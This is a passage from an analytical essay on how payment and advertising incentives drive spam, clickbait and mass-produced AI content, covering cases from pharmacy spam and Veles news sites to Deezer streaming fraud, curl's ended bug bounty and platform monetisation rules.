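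The pharmacy business was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less thorough. Its sellers adapted in several ways:

- **Screening customers.** Fourteen programmes telephoned buyers to check their orders, and some demanded a photo of an identity card or a prescription. This made test purchases harder but also put off real customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through.
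- **Avoiding the complainant.** Only a brand's owner could complain that a seller was infringing it. Two software sellers therefore removed the complaining company's products and went on selling pirated copies of other companies' software. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil, which fewer customers would recognise.
- **Disguising payments.** In 2010, about 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code for drugs. By the last two months of the study, nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. A software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.
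- **Changing the payment method.** Pharmacies that lost their card accounts tried Western Union, electronic cheques and cash on delivery. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, without success.

Most of these tactics lost the sellers money or customers even when they worked. A test of spammers' capabilities would not have shown this effect, because the botnets could still send as many emails as before.

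The effect on the total amount of spam is uncertain. In *PharmaLeaks*, a blog post about the study of the leaked records, Krebs (2012) wrote that spam had recently fallen to its lowest recorded share of email but had been rising slowly since April. He wondered whether the trend would continue as other programmes competed for the customers of GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion. Cutting off one seller can leave more customers for the rest, so the software manufacturer had to pursue every seller.

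### From selling pills to selling attention

Affiliates also found customers outside email. The highest-paid affiliate in the leaked pharmacy records advertised on the web and made $4.6 million. As people spent more time on social media, it became possible to make money from them without selling them anything.

The best-known example comes from Veles, a town of about 45,000 people in what is now North Macedonia. Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander reported for BuzzFeed News that young people there ran at least 140 websites about American politics before the 2016 US election. The site operators posted links on Facebook and earned advertising money when people clicked through. Some had tried articles favouring Bernie Sanders, but nothing did as well on Facebook as articles favouring Donald Trump. In *Wired*, Samanth Subramanian described one operator earning nearly $16,000 from two pro-Trump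 sites between August and November, about 11 times what someone on the average Macedonian salary of $371 a month would have made.

These sites didn't need drugs, suppliers or an account for taking card payments. The writers didn't need much English either, because they could copy articles from American websites. Advertising networks such as Google's AdSense handled the money.

Facebook also began paying publishers more directly through Instant Articles, a programme that displayed articles inside the Facebook app and gave publishers a share of the advertising revenue. It opened the programme to publishers worldwide in 2016. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that clickbait farms in several countries made money from the programme and AdSense by publishing sensational or copied stories. In Myanmar, legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement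 on Facebook in 2015. A year after Instant Articles became available there, they ran two of the ten, and by 2018 they ran none.

This timing is consistent with the payments having attracted the farms. But Facebook was growing quickly in Myanmar, and larger audiences would have attracted them too. A better test would compare similar countries that got the programme at different times.

The pill sellers and the clickbait farms both relied on reaching people almost for free and on a few companies to deliver the money, though they used different technology. Pharmacy programmes paid only for completed sales, so affiliates had reason to try different kinds of advertising and keep whatever worked. The website owners in Veles similarly tried stories about different politicians and kept whatever worked. A forecaster in 2015 who asked what would earn the most clicks per hour of work might have expected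 sensational political stories, but probably wouldn't have predicted that they would come from Veles.

Both businesses could produce the text they needed without a language model. Storm's software automatically altered each email to get past filters, and the clickbait farms could copy their articles. If a language model had doubled the sales from Storm's emails, revenue would have risen to $15.72 per million emails, and a spammer who paid $80 to send a million would still have lost money. Breaking even would have required about 20 times as many sales. A model that helped emails get past spam filters might have made more difference, because few reached an inbox at the large providers.

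### Where the analogy with card payments breaks down

The spam studies are good evidence that cutting off payments can limit an abuse, at least when sellers depend on cards. This approach has also worked on some sellers of illegal services. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied businesses that charge to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and found that interfering with their payments could limit their activity and make accepting payments riskier.

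Cryptocurrency weakens the argument about payment bottlenecks, because no bank has to approve the seller. In the same year that *Priceless* described the software sellers' failure with Bitcoin, *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) examined more than 24,400 items for sale on an anonymous online market that used Bitcoin. Bitcoin probably worked there because people who had gone looking for a hidden market were willing to learn how to pay, while someone who had clicked on an advertisement for cheap software could go elsewhere. Ransomware victims may have no such choice if they want their files back. Cryptocurrency therefore helps most when the person paying is determined or desperate, so a forecaster should ask who is paying as well as which payment methods exist.

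Direct payouts from platforms have an even narrower bottleneck than the one Levchenko and colleagues found. A pharmacy could try one bank after another, but only Facebook can pay a Facebook bonus. A platform can also stop a payout without help from a foreign bank. An account owner who loses payouts can still open new accounts, send readers to a website with other advertisements or move to a different platform, but has to rebuild an audience or accept lower pay.

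On the other hand, the company that controls the bottleneck may have less reason to close it. Banks that served pill sellers faced fines from the card networks, and brand owners who were losing sales had good reason to keep complaining. A platform that pays for clickbait also earns advertising revenue from it, and the people who lose out are mostly readers and honest publishers, who can't fine the platform. The card studies therefore help predict what abusers will do if their payments stop, but not whether a platform will stop those payments.

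## AI content made for payouts and advertising

Some of the people who posted AI pictures on Facebook had been in the clickbait business for years. In a 2024 study, DiResta and Goldstein looked at the history of several Pages older than the popular image generators. These Pages had mostly posted links to websites, but they later posted more often and switched to eye-catching AI pictures, perhaps because their owners thought Facebook would show pictures to more people than links. The owners already had followers and a way to earn money from clicks, so they could profit from an image generator as soon as they had one.

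### AI pictures on Facebook

DiResta and Goldstein found their 125 Facebook Pages by searching for captions that many Pages had copied, such as "Made it with my own hands", looking for other Pages connected to these, following up complaints from users, and noting what Facebook recommended to them. To decide whether pictures came from AI, they looked for mistakes, such as a statue with three hands, and for long runs of pictures in the same style. In April 2024 the Pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681.

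This method was a good way to find AI spam, but the researchers couldn't use it to estimate how common the spam was, because they only included Pages that posted a lot of AI pictures. Almost all the captions they found were in English. They would also have missed anyone who removed pictures with obvious errors, such as statues with three hands.

The researchers sorted the Pages into spam, scams and other creators. Spam Pages posted low-effort content very often, and either used clickbait to send people to an outside website or gained followers in suspicious ways, such as from fake accounts. Scam Pages sold products that didn't exist, lied about who ran them, or had been stolen or bought from someone else. The other creators posted many unlabelled AI pictures but did nothing clearly manipulative.

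Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, often after covering a completely different subject. A touring rock band's Page with about 9,400 followers became "Life Nature" on 29 December 2023 and started posting AI pictures. It gained 328,900 followers between 31 December and 6 January. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the Page. Other Pages had belonged to a church in Georgia and a windmill seller. Taking over an old Page gives a spammer an existing audience, though some Pages gained followers so suddenly after the name change that many of those followers were probably fake.

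The spam Pages usually posted a picture and put a link in the first comment. Some links led to content farms full of ads, where much of the text also seemed to be AI-generated. The scam Pages implied that they sold whatever was in the picture. When people commented that they liked it, apparently fake accounts offered to sell it to them or asked for personal details.

Facebook's recommendations probably helped spammers, because a spammer with a striking picture no longer needed many followers to reach a large audience. Posts from sources that users had no connection to rose from 8% of views in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. That quarter, an unlabelled AI picture of a kitchen was one of the most viewed posts on Facebook, with 40 million views. But image generators became popular during the same period, so these figures don't show how much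 of the effect came from the recommendations and how much from the new technology.

The owners' motive seemed obvious when a Page kept linking to the same website full of ads. Other Pages seemed to be building an audience for no visible purpose.

In 2024, an investigation by 404 Media found that one likely purpose of the pictures was to earn money from Facebook itself. It describes a video in which an Indian influencer, Gyan Abhishek, shows a Page full of starving children and disaster scenes. He stops at an AI picture of a skeletal old man covered in bugs and tells viewers to make similar Pages to collect Facebook's "performance bonus", a payment to creators whose posts did well. He recommends targeting Americans because advertisers pay more to reach them. He mentions AI only when he explains where to get the pictures.

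Abhishek claimed in the video that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes, and that a picture with 700 likes "must have earned $100", though at his stated rate it would have earned $70. He was guessing at someone else's income, and people who teach money-making methods have reason to exaggerate. The video is good evidence of what would-be creators were hearing, but not of what Facebook paid them.

Meta, which owns Facebook, didn't deny paying for AI content. Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop* reprinted a statement in which Meta said it encouraged creators to use AI tools for "high-quality content" and acted against fake engagement whether or not AI was involved.

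People were still using the method a year later. In August 2025, BBC News reported that people in Pakistan were posting AI pictures of invented Holocaust victims on Facebook. One of them had published a screenshot with a claim of $20,000 in social media payouts, and another that appeared to show 1.2 billion views in four months. The BBC couldn't verify the earnings. If both screenshots cover the same posts, the income was less than two cents per 1,000 views. That would match Abhishek's rate only if the posts got one like per 6,000 views.

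### X, TikTok and YouTube

X, formerly Twitter, shares revenue with some of its users. Sherwood News reported in 2024 that people in Vietnam were programming large numbers of AI bots to collect likes and payouts there. In November 2025, X began to display the country where each account was apparently based. Users noticed that several large accounts posing as American Trump supporters were listed in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh, which resembles the pro-Trump websites run from Veles, North Macedonia, in 2016. But the locations were sometimes wrong, and they don't show whether the owners used AI or whether X paid them.

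The nonprofit AI Forensics reported in late 2025 that 354 TikTok accounts specialising in AI content had published 43,000 posts and received 4.5 billion views in about a month. Some accounts posted up to 70 times a day. The posts averaged about 105,000 views each. TikTok reportedly pays $0.50 to $1 per 1,000 views, so an average post would earn $52 to $105 if every view qualified for payment. Many views probably didn't, and a few popular posts may account for most of the total. AI Forensics also looked for successful AI accounts, so someone starting a new one should expect to earn much less.

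In 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing checked the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 in all, and found that 278 published nothing but AI slop. Kapwing estimated that these channels earned about $117 million a year in total, or $421,000 each on average. It based this on public view counts, so the true figure could be quite different. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account, and 104 of the first 500 videos YouTube showed it were AI slop.

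Slop-only channels made up less than 2% of the most popular channels but about 21% of what one new user saw. The two figures measure different things, and one account is a small sample. Still, a creator who sees so many AI videos could easily overestimate how many people make a living from them.

### AI-written news sites

Companies that advertise across the web usually leave the choice of individual websites to software. In programmatic advertising, software auctions the space on a page while the page loads, and the winning ad appears there. A content farm can therefore earn money from companies that have never heard of it.

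NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had counted 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, in 16 languages including Tagalog and Czech. It uses software from Pangram Labs to find sites with a lot of AI-written text, and its analysts then check the results. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* explains that NewsGuard counts a site only if it has a substantial share of AI content, does not disclose this, and looks like the work of human journalists.

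NewsGuard's first count, in April 2023, used a different method and found only 49 sites. *The rise of AI generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then used software to check that most of the text on each site came from AI. This would catch site owners who had pasted in a chatbot's refusals along with its articles, but miss those who removed such phrases. Some of the increase since 2023 must therefore come from better detection.

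The recent growth rate may overstate how quickly people are opening AI content sites. NewsGuard reported that its total had more than doubled in a year, to 3,006, and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to that total means adding about 1,500 sites, or an average of 125 a month. Either people had started opening sites much faster, or new detection software was finding older ones that analysts had missed.

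Not every site exists to make money. NewsGuard's definition includes propaganda, and The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* describes an earlier tally that separately listed 167 Russian-linked sites posing as local news and spreading false stories about the war in Ukraine. The number of sites therefore doesn't measure how strongly advertising attracts people to AI publishing.

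In June 2023, The Verge described a NewsGuard investigation that found advertisements for more than 140 brands, including Citigroup and Subaru, on AI-written news sites. Google removed its advertisements from many of these sites but left them on others. The sites therefore had a source of income, though it may not have been large. On forums, some website owners complain that their income is shrinking.

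Low writing costs alone do not explain how many AI articles are published. The marketing firm Graphite ran detection software on a sample of 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and 2025. The share attributed to AI rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT, then levelled off at around half from May 2024, even though models kept improving. In a separate analysis, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. It suspects that publishers stopped expanding because AI articles did badly in search and so attracted few readers.

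That explanation fits the payout theory, but newer models may also write text that is harder for the software to detect. Graphite's count would also include articles from a local newspaper that used AI to cut costs rather than to produce clickbait. Jenna Russell and colleagues used Pangram's software on 186,000 articles from American newspapers in 2025 and found that about 9% were at least partly AI-written.

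### AI songs and royalty fraud

Music provides better evidence, because the French streaming service Deezer measures both how many AI songs people upload and how often listeners play them. Since January 2025 it has used software that looks for faint traces music generators leave in a recording. Deezer estimates in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that the software misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000.

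Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The same article reports the November 2025 figures. The April 2026 figures below come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and the latest figures come from a Deezer announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

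| | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Share of all plays | Share of AI plays that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | 85% (in 2025) |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |

Across all music on Deezer, 8% of plays were fraudulent in 2025. If the 2025 fraud rate for AI music still holds, real people listening to AI songs account for about 0.15% to 0.45% of plays.

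Part of the reason is that Deezer keeps songs it identifies as AI out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few people come across them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the company did this partly to find out how many people would seek out AI music. The low number of real plays is therefore not a fair measure of how much people would listen to AI music if Deezer treated it like any other music. The policy also raises the fraud rate, because it reduces plays by real listeners but not by bots.

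The figures count plays rather than uploaders, so they don't quite establish the conclusion in Wendel's announcement that people upload AI songs mainly to commit fraud. If a few fraudsters ran bots while thousands of hobbyists uploaded songs that nobody played, most plays of AI music would be fraudulent even though most uploaders were honest. Many songs probably do go unheard, since Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would delete AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if they see AI music as a fraud problem.

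The figures also suggest that AI was not essential to streaming fraud. Even if AI songs had 3% of all plays in 2025 and 85% of those plays were fraudulent, fraudulent plays of AI songs would be about 2.6% of all plays, while fraudulent plays of every kind were 8%. At least two-thirds of fraudulent plays were therefore of songs that Deezer hadn't identified as fully AI-generated.

AI can supply a fraudster with variety. Michael Smith, the North Carolina man whose bots earned him more than $8 million, needed hundreds of thousands of songs because a streaming service would notice if one song suddenly got an enormous number of plays (The Washington Times, 2026). Under the plan he described in 2017, his bots would play songs about 661,000 times a day. Each song would get more than 6,600 plays a day in a catalogue of 100 songs, but only about three in a catalogue of 200,000.

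The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*, so it began years before websites could turn a typed description into a finished song. Smith had the bots first and then ran short of music. Prosecutors quoted an October 2018 email in which he told his associates that "we need to get a TON of songs fast" to get around the streaming services' fraud controls. He got the songs from the head of an AI music company, and they didn't have to be good because hardly anyone would hear them.

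Someone who had studied how royalties work and how streaming services catch fraud could have predicted a demand for huge numbers of mediocre songs. A capability evaluation of a music generator would probably test whether it could imitate a famous singer or fool a listener, but Smith's scheme didn't depend on either.

The money came from other musicians, because streaming services generally divide a pool of revenue according to plays. Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to give up $8,091,843.64. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors wanted him to serve close to four years, more than twice the sentence he received. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this its first criminal case of AI-assisted streaming fraud, so other fraudsters may still think they are unlikely to go to prison.

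AI uploads to Deezer kept rising through 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though Deezer doesn't pay royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent. This could still fit the payout explanation, because musicians usually upload through a distributor, which sends the same song to many streaming services at once. Someone hoping to make money on Spotify may add to Deezer's count regardless of what Deezer pays.

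### Uploads that few people buy

CGTrader is an online shop where designers sell 3D models of objects such as cars or furniture to people who use them to make games, films and 3D prints. *Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the shop began accepting AI-generated models in about mid-2025. Selling them there is allowed, so it is not misuse, but the shop is a useful test of whether people produce AI content only where it pays.

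CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) reports that AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads in the year to May 2026, but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. In the company's survey of buyers, 20% had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only after heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. For 3D printing, where a badly formed object may not print at all, only about 4% said they worked well.

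Despite buyers' reluctance, AI's share of uploads rose to 24.1% in the latest month, from about 14.8% a year earlier. A simple version of the payout theory, in which people make whatever sells best, would have predicted a decline.

The sellers may be more rational than they look. AI's share of purchases rose from about 1% to 3.5% over the year, proportionally faster than uploads rose, and someone who expected this to continue might want to start selling early. Comparing uploads with revenue is also somewhat unfair, because the shop has more than two million models and revenue includes sales of older ones, most of which people made without AI.

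Low sales alone don't mean that people will stop uploading AI-generated 3D models, because a model can earn very little and still be worth making. Suppose a designer spends 20 hours on a model that earns $100 on average, while someone using AI spends ten minutes on one that earns $5. The designer makes $5 an hour and the AI user makes $30. These numbers are invented, and CGTrader doesn't publish what its sellers spend.

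The extra supply can still reduce everyone's income. The number of 3D models for sale grew 18.5% over the year, while the number sold grew 5.1%. CGTrader reports that average prices fell 9.7%, with the largest drop among the lowest-rated models. These changes are consistent with early saturation, though human designers also contributed to the growth in supply.

CGTrader may not be typical. Rogelberg also describes a 2025 Stanford study of an art marketplace where buyers were drawn to AI-generated images and the number of these images grew quickly. Sellers there had an obvious reason to upload more. The market for smartphone apps looks more like the one for 3D models. Dennis Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis estimated that AI coding tools had increased the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026, but fewer apps were getting more than ten reviews. Zhang's comparison can't show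 that AI caused that drop.

### Hoped-for and actual earnings

People decide whether to make AI content before they know what it will earn, so its volume should depend at first on what they expect to earn. Their expectations are probably too high, because they mostly hear from creators who make money, who post screenshots of their earnings and sell courses. Pharmacy spam likewise attracted many people who earned very little.

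Chasing an unlikely success can make sense when each attempt is cheap. If one video in 1,000 earns $500 and the rest earn nothing, the average video earns 50 cents. Making videos at $20 each would therefore lose money on average. If AI reduces the cost to 10 cents, making them is profitable on average, but a person who posts 100 still has a 90% chance of earning nothing. Someone who posts 3,000 spends $300, expects to earn $1,500 and has only a 5% chance of earning nothing.

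This would explain why some accounts post dozens of times a day. It also means that the volume depends on both cheap generation and payouts. In the example, the videos are worth making only if each costs less than 50 cents, and if the platform stopped paying, they would not be worth making even at a cent each.

The low cost of generating content seems to explain much of the timing. Streaming services had been paying royalties for years, but AI uploads to Deezer rose ninefold between January 2025 and the summer of 2026. Royalties probably didn't change enough in that time to explain the rise, while music generators were getting better and easier to use. Payouts better explain where the content goes and what form it takes. A generator can draw a starving child for an audience in any country, but Abhishek told his viewers that traffic from America paid best.

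Some people also produce AI content for sites that don't pay them. Wikipedia received so many AI-written articles that in August 2025 its editors adopted a rule for quickly deleting the obvious ones. Some of the writers may have wanted to promote themselves or a client, and others perhaps thought they were helping. A forecaster who looked only for payouts would have missed these articles.

Changes in platforms' payment rules offer one way to separate these explanations, and following individual creators would be another. Facebook, YouTube and CGTrader know what they pay each account and how often it posts. If the hope of earning money drives the volume, most people who earn nothing should give up within a few months, and newcomers should replace them. If actual earnings drive it, most of the content should come from accounts that have been making money for some time. If people keep uploading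 for years without earning anything, they are probably doing it for fun or attention, or because continuing takes almost no money or effort.

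## What happened when payment rules changed

A platform can change its payment rules overnight while the AI models available to its users stay the same. If abuse then rises or falls, the new rules are a likely reason. Such a change is a natural experiment, a real event that lets researchers compare behaviour before and after it, or with and without it. Closing pill sellers' card accounts was an earlier example.

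Other things tend to change at the same time as payment rules. A platform that stops paying for AI content may also delete accounts, so a fall in uploads could come from the deletions. New models come out every few months, which could also affect uploads. People who lose their income on one site may move to another, so a fall in abuse on the first site may not be a fall overall.

Platforms also change how they count views. In July 2026 YouTube listed kinds of AI content it would not pay for, and on 24 August it began counting a view as soon as a video starts playing. Previously, someone had to watch a long video for about 10 to 30 seconds before YouTube counted a view, according to Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*. Any increase in views of AI videos that autumn could be due entirely to the new counting method.

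### Curl stops paying for bug reports

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its maintainers used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Then they began receiving reports that AI had made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that named a nonexistent function and included a record of a crash that never happened.

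Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first tried to stop these reports without changing the payments. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that paying for reports had created "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

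If money was the motive, the invented reports should have stopped, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that they have been practically gone since spring 2026. Curl had also left HackerOne, the website that handled its reports, but it returned in March without a bounty and the invented reports didn't come back.

But the total number of reports rose. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying in May that curl was getting more than one a day, twice as many as in 2025 and four to five times as many as in 2024. For about a week in October, it received roughly ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. Every report in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, but most were accurate. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of real vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. Many of the other reports described ordinary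 bugs.

Better AI tools could explain the improvement even if ending the bounty had no effect. When someone asked why reports had suddenly improved so much, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all stopped paying for bugs in the same few months, so the tools probably account for much of the improvement.

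Some evidence points the other way. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reported in October that Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software, and that big technology companies were complaining about a flood of poorly researched AI reports. People who report bugs to Google can use the same tools as those who report to curl. If projects that pay still get many bad reports while projects that don't pay get few, then money attracts bad reports. Testing this would require judging reports from both kinds of project by the same standard, since Google and curl may define a bad report differently.

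Finding a flaw used to take a lot of skilled work, and the bounty made it worthwhile. Stenberg says that demonstrating the flaw, once the hard part, now takes "just a prompt or two". With so little effort needed, credit may be reward enough for people to send ten reports a day without payment, and some may be trying out or advertising an AI tool. Accurate reports aren't misuse, but the same could happen with slop. Ending the payments won't stop people who can make it with almost no effort and enjoy the attention.

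Curl had already stopped paying for reports when the accurate ones became overwhelming, so it could not reduce them by withdrawing payment. Instead, from 26 October 2026, it told people to report less serious flaws in public, where outsiders can help deal with them. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions were about such flaws.

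### Search rankings and video payments

A content farm earns advertising money only if people find it, so a change in search rankings can affect its income as much as a change in advertising rates. In March 2024 Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to rank well in search rather than to help readers. The rule applies whether people or AI wrote the pages.

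The share of AI-written articles in Graphite's sample levelled off about two months later. The timing fits, but two other changes at Google could also have taken readers away from content farms. On 5 March it updated its ranking system, which substantially increased Reddit's search traffic, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). On 14 May it began showing AI-written answers to searchers in the United States. The share may also have kept rising, if newer AI text was harder to detect.

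YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators. In July 2025 it changed the name of its rule against "repetitious" videos to "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule covered mass-produced videos. YouTube described this as a minor update because it had already refused to pay for such videos. The change in what people could earn may therefore have been small, so a small response would be weak evidence about whether payments matter.

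YouTube went further in 2026. In January it closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. In July it refused to pay for generic and repetitive content, "off-putting" or emotionally manipulative content, and AI personas. It still allows AI videos in general, according to McClure (2026) in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*.

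Kapwing's 2025 count of popular slop-only channels could serve as a baseline for measuring the effect. The January closures would distort a repeat count, because a closed channel disappears whether or not its owner cared about the money. It would be more informative to check whether channels that lost their payments but stayed open continued to post.

Outsiders don't know which channels those are. *TubeCensus* (2026) points out that researchers have had no reliable way to see even which creators are on YouTube and how their audiences change, so they can't study how the company's decisions affect what people make. It assembles a list of channels and their past subscriber counts from pages saved in the Internet Archive. The list would help show which channels grew, but not which ones YouTube was paying.

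### Music royalties

By August 2026 the streaming service Tidal had stopped paying royalties on AI songs. This evidently didn't solve the problem, and in late November Tidal announced that it would ban AI songs altogether. Kotaku reported that it was deleting 29 million songs.

This is weak evidence against the payout theory. As with Deezer, people hoping to earn money on Spotify would have kept adding songs to Tidal through their distributors. Many of the songs may also date from before Tidal stopped paying.

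YouTube may soon provide a better test. *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026), citing *Variety*, reported on 5 December that YouTube would exclude AI music from the royalties it pays out of Premium subscriptions and could announce the change as early as 7 December. AI songs could still earn advertising money if they met YouTube's requirement that videos be original.

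Creative Bloq had argued in August that subscription services have more reason than YouTube to act against slop. Subscription services divide a pool of money among musicians, so every play of an AI song takes money from the artists they want to keep. On an ad-funded service, an extra video gives the company another place to sell ads. The reported plan fits this argument well, since YouTube would remove AI songs from the shared pool but keep them on its ad-funded service.

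It would also remove royalties from Premium while leaving advertising income in place, which would help researchers compare their effects. Premium is presumably more popular in some countries than in others. If royalties attract AI music, uploads aimed at countries with many Premium subscribers should fall most, and uploads that earn mainly from advertising should change little. New music generators couldn't easily explain this pattern, because they would be available in all of these countries. However, YouTube reportedly also plans new tools for detecting copied voices, which might discourage some uploads on their own.

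### Platforms that allow AI content but won't pay for it

Some platforms already let people post AI content but limit what they can earn from it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Of these, 27 had explicit rules on AI content, but only six limited how people could make money from it: DeviantArt, Medium, Patreon, Pixiv, Reddit and SoundCloud. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit did not allow people to earn anything from it.

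| Platform | Can people post AI content? | Can they earn money from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (articles) | Yes, but Medium doesn't promote articles written entirely by AI | No |
| Pixiv (art) | Yes, with a label | No |
| Reddit (discussion) | Yes | No |
| SoundCloud (music) | Yes, if they have the rights | Only if they used a SoundCloud partner's AI tool |
| DeviantArt (art) | Yes, with a label | Yes, with a label |
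| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | No | No |

Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube are not among the six, so the platforms with the largest audiences had no payment rule specifically for AI in mid-2025, while several smaller platforms for writing and art did. Gao and colleagues searched for rules that mentioned AI, so they would have missed a general rule against mass-produced videos. Their data also predate the categories that YouTube announced in July 2026.

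Comparing platforms can't easily isolate the effect of payments, even though people everywhere can use the same models. If payments drive the volume of AI writing, Medium should attract less of it than a similar site that pays for it. But a lower volume on Medium could also be due to its policy of not recommending these articles, or to its readers preferring human writers. The rules may also be poorly enforced, since Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Medium and SoundCloud, that explained how they detect people who break them.

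X took a narrower approach in 2026, when it decided to withhold revenue from people who post AI videos of war without labeling them as AI. People can follow this rule and still post the videos, so it should reduce the number of unlabeled videos more than the total number of AI videos.

Whether a penalty for hiding the use of AI gets people to label their videos depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose a fake war video earns $100 if viewers think it's real and $20 if it's labeled. If X catches someone hiding the use of AI, they lose the $100 and another $300 in future income. Hiding it is then more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. These figures are invented, but labels probably reduce the value of war footage a lot, because people watch it to see what really happened.

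In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) analyse this choice in a more general model, in which viewers value labelled content less and the platform's detector makes mistakes. They find that requiring labels is most profitable for the platform only when AI content is moderately good and saves creators a moderate amount of money. If AI content is poor, the rule does little except discourage creators from using AI. If it is very good, the rule discourages content that viewers would have liked. As AI improves, the platform profits most by relaxing enforcement and eventually giving it up. But that policy could be a bad one for war videos, where a more convincing fake can do more harm.

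### When abusers go elsewhere

Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, lost its mainstream payment companies and turned to cryptocurrency. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, mention this switch as one of several ways around such pressure. Others include using less reputable advertising networks and collecting money outside the platform. They read earlier research as showing that restrictions on earning money have had only limited success in deterring problematic content. The Civitai example shows how the business adapted but not how its users behaved, since many of them may never have paid or earned anything there.

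Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's own study measures displacement directly, though it follows a site's closure rather than a change in payment rules. MrDeepfakes was a large site for fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying a critical service provider had dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime.

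The researchers followed 4chan and two other sites for 48 weeks. To estimate what would have happened without the closure and the new law, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of posts about other kinds of pornography on the same sites. This combination had previously followed the same trend as deepfake activity. Deepfake posts and requests rose above the predicted level and stayed there.

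Some of the activity had probably moved from MrDeepfakes, but the study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the law, and on one site the increase began before either. The researchers conclude that deepfake activity moved between sites and did not decline overall. That goes a little beyond their data, because the growth on three other sites could have been smaller than the loss from MrDeepfakes. Still, someone tracking only MrDeepfakes would have wrongly concluded that the activity had stopped.

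Moving to another site may be harder for people who depend on payouts. Someone who shares deepfakes for free needs only another forum, while someone who lives on YouTube revenue needs another platform that pays and a new audience. A payment rule could therefore reduce total abuse even if closing a forum doesn't. This is a prediction from the theory, and it needs to be tested with the same kind of measurement across several sites.

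### Paying more for human work

A platform could also try to make using AI less attractive by paying more for what people make themselves, but it would have to tell the two kinds of content apart. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform that can't tell them apart and sees only how much each item earns.

In the model, each creator can make one item by hand at a cost, make one with AI for free, or do nothing. People who work by hand make the kind of thing they like, and their tastes match the viewers'. AI produces a random item, and it produces too many of some kinds and too few of others. AI items are otherwise just as good. Each item earns its creator:

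(1 − γ) × (p ÷ q)^α

Here γ is the platform's share of the revenue, p is the share of viewers who want items in a given category, and q is the share of items in that category. α, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly income falls as the category becomes crowded.

On a hypothetical dog-picture site, half the viewers want common breeds and half want rare ones, but 90% of AI pictures show common breeds. The platform keeps 45% of revenue, α is 0.5, and a handmade picture costs exactly what it would earn if supply matched demand. In the model's solution for these values, 95% of pictures are AI-made and only 14% show rare breeds. A few people still make rare-breed pictures by hand because these are scarce enough to earn well.

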